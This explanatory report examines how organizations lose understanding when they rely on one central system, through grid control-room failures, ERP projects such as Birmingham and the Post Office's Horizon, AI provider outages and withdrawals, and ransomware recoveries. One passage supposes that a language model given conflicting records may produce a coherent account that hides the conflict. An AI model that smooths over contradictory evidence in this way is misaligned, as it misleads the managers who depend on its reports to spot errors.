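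Brian Fontes, head of the National Emergency Number Association, replied that the outage was no reason to fear newer, internet-based 911 systems, since the affected centres still used the older design. He had a point. The 81 centres were vulnerable because they shared a route, regardless of how old its technology was, and the same reasoning applies to AI layers.

In the outage, unlike in the other two cases, dispatchers lost the calls themselves rather than an interpretation of them. The outage shows how a fault at a shared hub can affect dozens of organizations that are otherwise working normally, but not whether people can still make sense of a situation after years of help from software.

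### How often control rooms lose their systems

These failures are famous because they ended badly or nearly did. A fairer estimate of the risk must also count the times a control room lost its system and no harm followed.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, collects such cases. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that utilities and coordinators had 42 significant failures of energy management systems in 2024. In 27 of them, a control centre completely lost its ability to monitor or to control the grid. In another ten, a control centre lost its state estimator or the program that calculates the effect of further failures. None of the 42 caused any loss of generation, transmission lines or supply to customers.

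There were 33 such failures in 2023, but the overall trend from 2020 to 2024 was downward. Over those five years the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and the systems were available 99.992% of the time. If the availability figure is an average per system, each system was down for about 40 minutes a year on average.

Regional figures for 2025 are similar. MRO (2026), the reliability organization for much of the central United States and two Canadian provinces, counted four failures, lasting 84 minutes on average. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists three failures in the western grid in the last quarter of the year. Averages from so few cases vary widely. MRO's was 234 minutes in 2022 and 49 minutes in 2023.

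Many of the causes are mundane. Software faults caused the most outages between 2020 and 2024, followed by communication and maintenance problems. In some cases, operators at one control centre lost access to the systems they were running at another because a licence for the network connection expired or a firewall interfered. At another utility, somebody replaced a failed clock and set up its time signal incorrectly. All four of MRO's failures happened during or shortly after routine maintenance. An AI layer that depends on dozens of connectors, passwords and licences will have many chances to fail in these ways.

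The statistics are good evidence about outages but poor evidence about silent failures, because people can report only failures that they notice. A control room that loses its displays will be counted, but one that shows an old reading for half an hour may not be. The statistics also leave out many short failures, because they include only those that seriously affect operating decisions for at least thirty minutes.

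A single year without a loss of power is also consistent with a real risk. If one failure in fifteen led to a loss of power, a year with 42 failures would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing without any. The absence of losses in 2024 shows that these failures don't usually end in blackouts, but it doesn't show that they never will.

### Why so few of these failures become blackouts

NERC's figures don't show which protections made the difference, but the way a grid works suggests several.

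Because electricity doesn't flow through the control room's computers, power plants keep running and lines keep carrying power when the screens go dark. Automatic switches near each line still disconnect it if there is a fault. Operators can no longer see or adjust the grid, but for an hour it may need little adjustment. The carrier would have the same protection if its layer only reported on the vans, since drivers could still set out with yesterday's routes, but not if agents in the layer also issued the routes each morning.

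Operators also aim to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line or power plant. If they are following this rule when their screens fail, one further fault shouldn't cause a blackout. FirstEnergy's operators did not know that they were no longer following it after 15:05.

So an outage usually does harm only if it coincides with other trouble. If the carrier had 20 difficult mornings in 250 working days, a layer failure on one random morning would have an 8% chance of hitting a difficult one. Maintenance can be safer because staff can schedule it for a quiet day. The risk is higher when the other trouble also makes an outage more likely. Ice that blocks the roads could also bring down a depot's internet connection, and people might send the layer far more questions on a difficult day. In London, the system's failures added to its own workload.

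When a control room loses its integrated picture, people outside it can help, because neighbouring utilities and coordinators receive much of the same data. Grid operators must also have backup arrangements for losing a control centre, and they rehearse for emergencies. According to Texas RE, the reliability organization for most of Texas, 378 organizations and about 28,000 people took part in GridEx, a continent-wide emergency exercise, in November 2025. Grid operators have practised for decades, but the exercise still found that coordinators needed better ways to communicate with each other and that organizations should prepare clear contact directories in advance.

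Backups also need attention. One of the lessons NERC (2026) shared with the industry concerns a failover, the switch from a main control system to its backup. In 2003, a failover carried the fault over to the backup, and in London, a failover brought down the whole system.

### What would be different with an AI layer

The human mistakes in these cases could easily happen in an ordinary company. IT staff may repair a connector without telling the managers who have been reading old data. A supplier may phone about an unpaid invoice, and a clerk may answer that the system shows it as paid. If the layer has been right all year, the clerk has more reason to believe it than the FirstEnergy operator had to believe his alarms.

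An organization that relied on one AI system would lack some important protections that a grid has, though. Physics requires that power flowing into a substation flow out again, apart from small losses, so a false reading will often conflict with the others. A state estimator uses this to find errors, and when it can't reconcile the data, it reports a large mismatch or gives no result. When this happened at MISO, it had no dependable model for nearly four hours, but anyone who looked at the result could see the failure. A language model given conflicting information may instead produce a coherent account that hides the conflict.

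Companies have only a few rules of this kind. Their accounts have to balance, for example, but no law of nature connects an invoice with a worn brake or a mechanic's remark.

The grid's many owners can also check one another. AEP could contradict FirstEnergy because it had its own instruments at the other end of the line and staff to watch them. At the carrier, the workshop, finance and the depots all report to the same layer. Customers and suppliers are the nearest equivalent to AEP, but they see only their own parcels and invoices, and they usually find out after something has gone wrong.

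Grid operators know what they are trying to rebuild because they have a list of lines and can ask whether each one is in service. A manager who wants to know why deliveries are slipping may not know whether to ask about vans, staff, weather or money. Operators also run the grid every day while their system works, even if they rely heavily on its alarms, but managers in a company where only the AI system has the full picture may no longer do the corresponding work.

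Most companies would be much safer than a grid operator in one respect, because they would have more time to find out what was happening. After the Sammis–Star line disconnected in 2003, the grid broke up into separate islands within about six minutes, too quickly for anyone to work out the situation by phone. A parcel carrier usually has hours, and its managers can send someone to look in the yard.

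No regulator collects data on outages of company-wide AI layers as NERC does for energy management systems, so nobody knows whether 77 minutes would be a long outage for an AI layer. A company that wants to know how long its outages usually last will have to keep its own log, including the times when the layer was running but wrong.

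## What happened when companies put their records into one ERP system?

Many organizations began moving their scattered records into ERP (enterprise resource planning) systems in the 1990s, long before AI could help. These systems, such as those from SAP and Oracle, run finance, purchasing, stock, payroll and similar functions from one shared database. An ERP system stores records and adds them up but mostly leaves people to work out what they mean, so it replaces less human work than an AI layer would. Its history still shows what happens to local knowledge when everybody works from one central record, and how hard that record can be to challenge.

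### How one entry changes what every department sees

Without an ERP system, each department tends to have its own program and its own list of suppliers, and the lists often disagree. Linking twelve programs directly to one another takes 66 connections, while linking each of them to a shared database takes twelve.

Suppose the invented parcel carrier had installed an ERP system years before its AI layer. A buyer orders 40 sets of brake pads at £85 each. The workshop can see at once that they are coming, and finance can see that the carrier will owe £3,400. When the pads arrive, the storekeeper enters 40, and the system raises the stock, its value and the carrier's debts in a single step. When the invoice comes, the system compares it with the order and the delivery record, and holds back payment if the three differ. Accountants call this a three-way match. It catches many mistakes because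 the buyer, the storekeeper and the supplier each produced one of the documents.

The software also makes everyone follow the same procedure. If the storekeeper can record deliveries only against an order, and a mechanic buys two sets from a nearby garage, somebody has to enter an order afterwards or the stock figure will be wrong.

Suppose the storekeeper types 400 instead of 40. The workshop sees plenty of brake pads in the system, the buyer stops ordering them, and finance overstates the stock by £30,600. A manager who asks all three departments will get the same answer, because all three are reading the same entry. Staff will discover the mistake when the invoice arrives or somebody opens the cupboard. When the workshop still kept its own stock card, a manager could have found the error by comparing the card with finance's figure.

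### A hospital where managers saw more and staff decided little more

Researchers predicted two ways ERP systems might change power inside organizations. Staff who could see the whole process might make more decisions themselves, or managers might gain "panoptic control", named after the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching.

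In *Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems as a technology of power*, Sia and colleagues (2002) looked for both effects at a Singapore hospital that had replaced its old administrative software because of the millennium bug. They interviewed 23 people for about 27 hours in total and surveyed 260 users (206, according to a published review of the paper). Users reported that the system tracked more of their work and made it more visible to managers and colleagues, but they did not report significantly more power to make decisions.

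Sia and colleagues think the software could have supported either outcome. They found that managers deliberately resisted giving staff more freedom and worked to recover power they had lost because of the new system. The extra surveillance was partly unintended, but managers quickly learned to use it. The research began seven months after the hospital finished installing the system, so people had to judge the old arrangement from memory.

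*A Contingency Analysis of Post-Bureaucratic Controls in IT-Related Change* (Tang, Soh and colleagues, 2000), an earlier conference paper by members of the same research group, gives more detail about how this happened. It draws on interviews with staff at a hospital for women and children, which may be the same hospital. Of 28 key users, 17 described greater visibility, three described more power to decide, and three described a lack of that power.

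Managers at this hospital used to get workload figures at the end of the month. With the ERP system, they could look them up at any time, and colleagues could see who had entered a transaction. Because each department's work now fed straight into the next one's, early mistakes also became more obvious. But a few people lost information. One said the standard reports were unsuitable and they now had to track staff performance by hand.

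The software tracked a patient's case from start to finish, so one employee could have handled the whole case and corrected errors sooner. But the hospital kept the same departments it had had for twenty years, partly because it was short of staff. Some users also turned down wider responsibilities, which they saw as extra work. Tang and colleagues planned to compare the hospital with a prison service that was redesigning jobs along with its software. They expected staff there to gain more power, but had no results yet.

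These studies are small and concern power rather than understanding, but they suggest that two organizations could install the same system and end up with very different amounts of local judgement. For example, the parcel carrier's AI layer did not require anyone to drop the morning call.

### Replacing the person who knows how everything works

An organization may turn to a central system because it already depends too much on one person. *Enterprise resource planning and the post bureaucratic organization* (Lowe and Locke, 2008) describes a medium-sized organization whose managers had relied on a key employee's knowledge. The managers shifted that reliance to an ERP system and an outside vendor's support. But they needed the same employee's help to install the system, and the system's main users had to trust one another.

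The managers' motive was reasonable, since one employee can fall ill or resign, while a vendor can usually send somebody else. But a vendor's consultant who knows the software may not know why the organization gives one customer an extra week to pay. If the managers never asked the employee about such arrangements, the organization will lose that knowledge when the employee leaves.

### Norsk Hydro: a control system that local sites took over

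Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian industrial group, tried to use an ERP system to unite its European fertilizer business. It had bought companies across the continent and let them run themselves. When fertilizer prices fell very low in 1992, the division's managers decided to integrate the companies into one operation. According to Hanseth and Braa's *Technology as traitor*, local managers and nearly all employees saw no need for this, and nothing changed. In 1994 the division chose SAP as the common system for its 72 sites, and the integration plan became part of the SAP project.

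The first pilot needed three months of intensive support before it worked properly, according to eight2late's blog post *The ERP paradox* (2011). Teams from five regions tested the pilot and found more than 1,000 problems that each required a change. Some arose because countries had different rules on accounting, tax and the environment. Others came from practical differences, such as whether a site moved its fertilizer by rail, truck or river boat.

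Head office needed the local staff to explain all this, and the staff used this to take control of the design. They slowed the project to a pace they preferred and had the software adapted to each site. Norsk Hydro ended up with many linked variants of the software instead of one common system.

Once the SAP systems were in place, they were very hard to change. Someone in the oil division, which had its own SAP system, compared SAP to concrete: "it's very flexible until it sets". Because the parts were closely connected, a change to one could require changes everywhere. One upgrade stopped the SAP system for nine days. The fertilizer division set up a company in Paris with no staff, mainly because SAP required a single point through which factories and sales offices could trade with each other.

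Hanseth, Ciborra and Braa (2001), in *The Control Devolution ERP and the Side-effects of Globalization*, conclude that companies buy ERP systems to gain control, but the side effects reduce it. The Norsk Hydro case partly supports this. Head office lost control of the design, but the project also put people in touch with sites they had known nothing about, and they began to compare ways of working. Hanseth and Braa say that the organization changed much faster than before SAP, though more slowly than head office wanted. They were describing a single company, and its project was unfinished. *Implementing multi-site ERP projects* also examines central and local control, at another Norwegian company, Statoil, whose SAP project had more than 15,000 users and a budget of half a billion dollars.

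Norsk Hydro's difficulties are partly reassuring about the risk of a sole holder. The sites kept much of their knowledge, and some influence, because head office could not build the ERP system without them.

### Birmingham loses track of its money

Birmingham City Council, one of Europe's largest local authorities, replaced its old SAP software with Oracle's in April 2022. In autumn 2023 its auditor, Grant Thornton, reported in *Birmingham City Council External Audit 2020-21 to 2023-24* that the council had been unable to produce accounts for the financial year that ended in March 2023, or to give an up-to-date financial position for the year then under way. The council was relying on manual workarounds, and payments to some suppliers had suffered.

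The council had launched the system even though the project was rated "red". It had also adapted the software to its own ways of working, and several adaptations failed, including a tool for matching the council's books with its bank statements, according to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026). Novaknown also reports that about £2 billion of transactions were assigned to the wrong place, and that for more than 18 months the system did not record who had changed what.

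The bank statements were a source of information independent of Oracle, since they came from the bank. But nobody can compare a big city's payments with its books by hand, so Birmingham had no practical way to use the statements without the matching tool.

People outside the finance department could not supply the missing figures. Even head teachers, who knew their schools well, depended on the central system for their budget figures. Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system* reported that head teachers waited several months to learn the size of their budgets, and that schools were threatened with bailiffs over unpaid bills.

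Staff who used the software must have seen problems early, yet Public Sector Executive reported that senior officers and councillors did not learn their full extent until April 2023, a year after the launch. Local Government Lawyer quotes the auditor's later finding that "either bad news was not welcome" or officers felt uncomfortable passing it on. The auditor's 2023 document says high turnover among senior officers had also weakened the council's "corporate memory". An AI system that read the staff's complaints might have alerted councillors much sooner, so Birmingham is also evidence of flaws in human reporting.

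Outside reviewers did not stop the launch. The suppliers also approved it, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*. Mark Stocks of Grant Thornton later told councillors there had been "an optimism bias", Computer Weekly reported. The public account is incomplete because Grant Thornton's published report omits its findings about the suppliers, which are legally privileged.

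### Did the software cause Birmingham's financial crisis?

On 5 September 2023 the council's finance director issued a section 114 report, a formal warning that a council cannot meet its commitments from the money it has. The immediate reason was equal pay. The council estimated that it might owe up to £760 million because some jobs held mainly by men had better pay or conditions than comparable jobs held mainly by women. In the auditor's view, Oracle contributed to the crisis but was not its fundamental cause. Oracle made it harder to control spending and find savings during it.

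Brackley and Leaver's *Value for money and accountability* (2024) gave Oracle a larger share of the blame. The University of Sheffield, where Brackley works, summarized the case as a misdiagnosis of the council's finances and also criticized the auditors and central government. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that the report contained "significantly inaccurate and misleading information" about the firm's role. Reliable accounts would have made it easier to tell how much of the trouble had causes other than the equal pay claims, though they would not have removed those claims.

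The recovery took years. In February 2025 the auditor expected no working finance system before 2026 (Eichler, 2025, *IT woes to cost Birmingham City Council more than £90m*). By March 2026 the council's finance director was saying that the existing version was fragile but now gave reliable information (Brock, 2026, *Councillor slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay*). The council had just postponed the launch of the rebuilt version from April to July. The rebuilt version went live in August 2026, and Novaknown cites council papers that report no "showstopper" faults. It does not cover schools.

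Published costs differ widely, partly because they cover different things. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* gives the highest figure for money already spent, which is hard to reconcile with the lower total reported a year later.

| Date | Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | *Birmingham City Council External Audit 2020-21 to 2023-24* | £100 million | Expected total, against £38.7 million approved in March 2021 |
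| February 2025 | Eichler, citing the auditor | At least £90 million | Cost above the original budget of about £19 million |
| 2025 | Computing | £171 million | Money already spent, with some estimates of the final cost reaching £200 million |
| March 2026 | Brock | £144 million | Forecast for 2018–19 to 2027–28, including the first launch, support and the relaunch |
| November 2026 | Novaknown | £128.1 million | Both attempts to install the system |

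Novaknown also cites a broader estimate of £216.5 million by April 2026 from the Audit Reform Lab, the Sheffield group behind Brackley and Leaver's report. This estimate includes lost savings and weaker tax collection as well as the project's costs.

Birmingham shows how long reconstruction can take once an organization has given up its old system. The council has to set a budget every year, and it could not rebuild full accounts in time. Oracle was in effect the sole holder of the information needed for that decision, and a bad one. But the installation was botched, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen if a system that had worked well for years suddenly stopped.

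### The Post Office believes Horizon over its branches

Birmingham's managers eventually accepted that their central record was wrong, but the British Post Office defended its own for about two decades, and innocent people went to prison. From 1999 the Post Office moved its branches' accounts to Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Like a full ERP system, Horizon brought together the records of thousands of branches, though it covered only counter sales, cash and stock.

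Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. They regularly counted their cash and stock and compared the result with Horizon's figure. When the count was lower, the Post Office usually expected them to make up the difference. A shortfall can result from theft, a mistake at the counter, or a software error, but the Post Office rarely gave serious attention to the possibility of a software error.

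Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry into the scandal, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted with the help of Horizon data, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data were accurate.

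The subpostmasters' counts were independent of Horizon, and they showed that something was wrong. But they didn't protect anyone, because the Post Office assumed Horizon was right. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the Post Office's helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won in 2007, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. Automation bias may explain some of the Post Office's behaviour, but it also had its money and reputation to protect.

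The subpostmasters had trouble combining their evidence, too. Each could see only their own branch, and the helpline told many of them that nobody else had the problem. After they found one another, 555 of them took the Post Office to court. In 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

A system's records can be right almost every time and still be poor evidence against a particular person. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and a software fault creates a large false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft and human error cause another 30 large shortfalls a year, roughly a third of the people facing one have done nothing wrong. The same problem would arise if the carrier used its AI layer to pick out drivers who might be stealing parcels.

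### What these failures leave out

Like the famous control-room failures, the Birmingham and Post Office cases can't show how often such systems fail. They are well known partly because public bodies face audits and public inquiries, while people rarely write reports about private companies whose ERP systems keep producing correct accounts.

ERP systems have also given local staff information and freedom they didn't have before. At the hospital that Tang and colleagues studied, a ward used to send a form to the admissions department and wait for it to return with printed labels. With the new system, the ward could admit the patient itself and print as many labels as the patient's condition required. Staff could also look up other departments' records and produce reports they once had to request from the IT department.

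Older studies disagree about who gains power from workplace computing. Tang and colleagues list sixteen, eleven of which looked at who made decisions. Four of those found that computing gave employees more say, three found that it gave them less, and four found no change or a mixture. One of the three, by Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), describes a situation close to Block's plan to have AI do work that managers used to do. Computers took over middle managers' work of gathering information, the organization removed those managers, and senior managers then made more of the decisions themselves. Block says it wants the opposite, with the people closest to the work making more decisions.

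### Why a summary is harder to trace than a ledger

An auditor who doubts the carrier's stock figure of £3,400 can open the total and see the entries behind it, each with a date, an amount, a user's name and an order number. Adding up the entries again gives the same total. Bookkeepers also record every transaction twice, as a debit and a credit, so the books won't balance if somebody enters only one. The books will still balance if both are wrong, as with the 400 brake pads, but the auditor can find out who typed the number and when.

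Suppose the AI layer reports that brake supply is the main risk this week. A manager can't verify that by adding up entries. The layer may cite three workshop tickets, and the manager can check that they are about brakes, but the tickets don't show whether icy roads were a bigger risk or whether the layer overlooked a fourth ticket saying that the parts had arrived. Asking the same question an hour later may also produce a different ranking. If the carrier logs which records the layer retrieved and which model version it used, an investigator can reconstruct much of what happened, but probably not why the layer ranked brakes first.

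A good audit trail helps only if it is switched on and the right people can read it. Birmingham's was off for more than a year. Subpostmasters had the strongest reason to examine the data behind Horizon's figures, but they could not examine much of it.

An AI layer should avoid some of the trouble that ERP systems cause. Norsk Hydro struggled to fit 72 sites into common procedures, but a language model can read each site's records in their existing form. Local staff could keep their own methods, and the company could change the layer without rebuilding everything around it. However, Norsk Hydro's head office had to consult local staff to make its software work. An AI layer may work well enough without that consultation, so the company may never learn what the records leave out.

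People at companies with ERP systems have also usually kept interpreting the figures themselves, as the carrier's managers did on the morning call. An AI layer takes over that work too, so an organization could probably lose more understanding than experience with ERP systems suggests.

People may also find it harder to defend themselves against the layer's judgements. A depot manager who disputes a stock figure can ask finance for the entry behind it. But if the layer reports to head office that the depot "struggles to plan ahead", the manager has no single entry to dispute and may have to answer a judgement drawn from hundreds of messages.

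## How long could an organization work if the AI layer stopped?

If the AI layer stops, the depots have to manage without it that same morning, whereas a depot manager's dispute with its judgement can wait until next week. How they cope depends on how long the outage lasts and how quickly people can work out for themselves what is happening.

### What the layer needs before it can answer

When a manager at the parcel carrier opens the layer, five things have to work. An identity service checks who the manager is. A cloud provider's computers run the layer's software. Data stores hold the copied records and the layer's memory. Connectors bring in the latest tickets and invoices. A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the language model that writes the answer.

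Suppose each of these works 99.9% of the time, so each is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The layer needs all five at once. If their faults are unrelated, the layer works 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%, and is down for nearly 44 hours a year.

Faults in real systems are often related, which reduces total downtime in this calculation. If all five components always failed together, the layer would be down for only 8.8 hours a year. Related faults are harmful when the carrier relies on one component as a backup for another.

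The carrier also has more than one connector. If it has twenty, each working 99.9% of the time, there will be about 173 hours a year when at least one is down. The layer will still answer during those hours, but without one of its sources, so connector outages are a likely cause of silent failure.

### Why the average misleads

Forty-four hours of downtime a year could be about 2,600 one-minute interruptions, which would irritate managers but not strand any vans. It could also be a single outage from Monday morning until late Tuesday night.

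The average also leaves out who else is affected. If the carrier's own software crashes, its suppliers and customers can still look things up and answer the phone. If a large cloud provider fails, many of them will be disrupted at the same time, and so will the IT contractors the carrier would normally call.

The timing of an outage also matters, and it isn't always random. An attacker can choose the carrier's busiest week. A government may cut off a provider during a war, when its own armed forces are using that provider's model.

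### What recent outages looked like

Many long outages start with routine work. In June 2025, a scheduled operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's AI servers off from the network, and recovery took longer because the company had no emergency tool for reconnecting them. On 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), a supplier's maintenance system changed more network equipment than intended, and the supplier's automatic defences against attack then blocked traffic. Two days later, a new configuration disrupted sign-in and other functions. Engineers removed it, but a bug let an automatic process put it back (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic traced the outage described in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) to a network fault in its own infrastructure.

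In October 2025, the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a failure that began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to a program that runs in several copies to keep the database's internet address up to date. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked that its instructions were the newest, but they were old by the time it acted on them, and it overwrote a newer version. A second copy then deleted the old instructions as out of date, which left the address blank. The automation couldn't repair this, so people had to.

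| Outage | Length | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 9–10 June 2025 | 15 h 24 min | At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, and about 25% of requests from other companies' software |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | 14 h 32 min | Failures in databases, sign-in, call centres and new servers |
| Anthropic, 26–27 March 2026 | 9 h 47 min | More errors from two Claude models |
| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | 6 h 42 min | Errors and delays in ChatGPT, Codex and file search, and for other companies' software |
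| OpenAI, 25 July 2026 | 51 min, then 34 min | Some users could not sign in or hold conversations |

These outages were serious enough for a public report, so they lasted longer than typical ones. Most were also partial. A person whose request fails can try again, but an integrating layer may call the model many times to produce one answer. If an answer takes ten calls and a quarter of calls fail, only about 6% of answers will get through without a retry. Retrying each failed call once raises that to about half.

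Several of these outages resumed after they seemed to be over. AWS restored the database in under three hours, but the system that manages its servers then had a larger backlog than it could handle, and engineers had no established procedure for this. Customers had trouble starting new servers until the afternoon, although those already running kept working. On 25 July, OpenAI's second disruption began 94 minutes after the first ended. If the carrier's managers had been phoning the depots and stopped at the first sign of recovery, they would have had to start again.

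Data can take even longer to restore. AWS also runs a call-centre service, whose callers heard busy tones or silence that day. AWS expected to finish filling in the missing call-centre data by 28 October, eight days after the outage. An AI layer that read those records in the meantime could have mistaken a gap for a day with few calls.

Customers of different AI companies can also lose service at the same time. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, among the services people couldn't reach during the AWS failure. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologized to affected "compute partners".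 Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, so a link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible, but no public information confirms one. OpenAI attributed at least part of its problems to a routing error.

### When the service is withdrawn

A provider will try to restore the service after a breakdown, but waiting won't help after a withdrawal, because somebody has decided that the customer should no longer have the service. Customers usually get some warning of a withdrawal, though. Providers tend to announce an old model's retirement months ahead, which gives customers time to test its replacement.

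Sometimes an organization gets very little warning before it loses a model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, whose chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, so a customer can lose a model because of a deal unrelated to how it uses the model.

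A provider can lose its own suppliers too. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX securities filing that describes agreements under which Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The parcel carrier would have no say in that decision and might not know the agreements existed.

The best-documented withdrawal so far is the Pentagon's removal of Claude. The US military used Claude in Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence for analysis. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Defence Secretary Pete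 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. A federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon in August (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in a separate case under a different law. Seventeen former officials from both parties have since asked that court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider…*, 2026).

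A customer could not have relied on the lawsuits to keep Claude available in the meantime. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The exclusion also covers contractors that build Claude into the Pentagon's systems, so a firm could lose its model over a dispute between two other parties.

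The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, and all of the Maven work "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The removal took longer than planned because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that relays the BBC's reporting. By the time it appeared in early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. This hurried replacement, ordered by the department's leaders, therefore took about seven months.

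Michael said Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men have an interest in that being true, and no independent assessment seems to be public. Even if they are right, the military never had to work without a model or the platform around it, because it kept Maven, with its data and connections, and could use Claude until a replacement was ready. Michael still called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic.

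### Working by hand after a cyberattack

Cyberattacks give a better idea of what happens when people lose a central system without warning. In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. Attackers use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. The company refused to pay and switched to manual procedures, with staff using pen and paper. At some plants, retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way.

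After a week, most of Hydro's business that presses aluminium into shapes was running at 70–80% of normal output, but the part that makes building systems such as windows and façades had almost stopped. Hydro estimated the cost at 550–650 million Norwegian kroner for the first half of the year. Manual work was possible because much of the machinery could run without the office computers, enough people remembered how to run it, and email still worked on phones, since an outside company hosted it. Memory is the least durable of these. The carrier could ask former managers to come back and run the morning call, but in ten years there may be none left to ask.

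The Japanese drinks company Asahi lost its ordering and shipping systems to ransomware on 29 September 2025. Its six main breweries were making beer again within days because the attack had not damaged their equipment, but staff had to take orders by phone, by fax and in person. They put the best-selling beers first. In October, Asahi's beer sales in Japan were more than 90% of the previous year's, but its soft-drink sales were only about 60%. Electronic ordering did not return until December.

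Asahi could manage partly because its customers knew what they wanted and could phone in their orders, and because a brewery can cut its range to a few products for a while. A car factory can't build cars with half the parts missing, and Jaguar Land Rover, which was attacked a month before Asahi, built none for about five weeks. The carrier is more like Asahi because it can deliver urgent parcels first, if somebody still knows which ones are urgent.

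Neither Hydro nor Asahi ran on an AI layer, and a carrier whose layer stops is better off than they were in one way and worse off in another. Ransomware can take out the tickets, invoices and stock lists, while the carrier can still open the workshop's own software. But staff at Hydro and Asahi had been interpreting their records themselves until the day of the attack, which the carrier's newer managers have not done.

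### What hospitals lose with their records

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mostly covers older people, to measure how patients were affected when ransomware attacks disabled US hospitals' computers. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in a hundred to about four. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

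The number of deaths is uncertain because few patients are in a given hospital when an attack starts. Attacks can also disable laboratory equipment and scanners, so not all the harm comes from missing records. Still, hospitals have trained staff who can examine patients directly, and many keep paper forms for when systems fail. If deaths rise even there, skilled staff don't fully make up for losing the information they usually share.

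A ransomware attack on one hospital also affects its neighbours. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while a nearby hospital group was recovering from ransomware in 2021. The median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, although neither department had lost its own systems. If an AI provider's outage hit every parcel carrier in a region, none of them could pass urgent deliveries to a competitor.

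An organization needs more than written procedures to keep working without its AI layer. Larsen and colleagues (2018) found 76 reports in which hospital staff linked a safety problem to the loss of electronic records. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the procedure for working without the records or had none to follow. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so hospitals where the procedure worked rarely appear in them.

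### How much harm an outage does to the carrier

Suppose the carrier's layer stops and harm begins two hours later, as in the earlier example of the stranded fleet. Managers are without a usable picture until the layer comes back or they finish rebuilding one, whichever happens first. Everything after the first two hours does harm. If they start rebuilding at once, the hours of harm are:

| Length of outage | Reconstruction takes 90 minutes | Reconstruction takes 6 hours | Reconstruction takes 3 days |
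|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.7 hours (OpenAI, July 2026) | 0 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 15.4 hours (OpenAI, June 2025) | 0 | 4 | 13.4 |
| 5 days | 0 | 4 | 70 |

The carrier that can rebuild its picture in 90 minutes gets through even a five-day outage without this kind of harm. It still has to keep the picture up to date, but a daily call that takes five hours of staff time would add up to only 25 hours over the five days. For a carrier that needs three days to rebuild, nearly every extra hour of outage adds an hour of harm. The same provider is therefore a much larger risk to the second carrier than to the first.

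Managers may delay rebuilding because they expect the layer to return at any moment. If they wait three hours and then need six to rebuild, a 15.4-hour outage will cause seven hours of harm instead of four. Nobody can tell at the start whether an outage will last one hour or fifteen. When rebuilding takes a few people a few hours, it makes sense to start immediately, even though the work will often turn out to be unnecessary.

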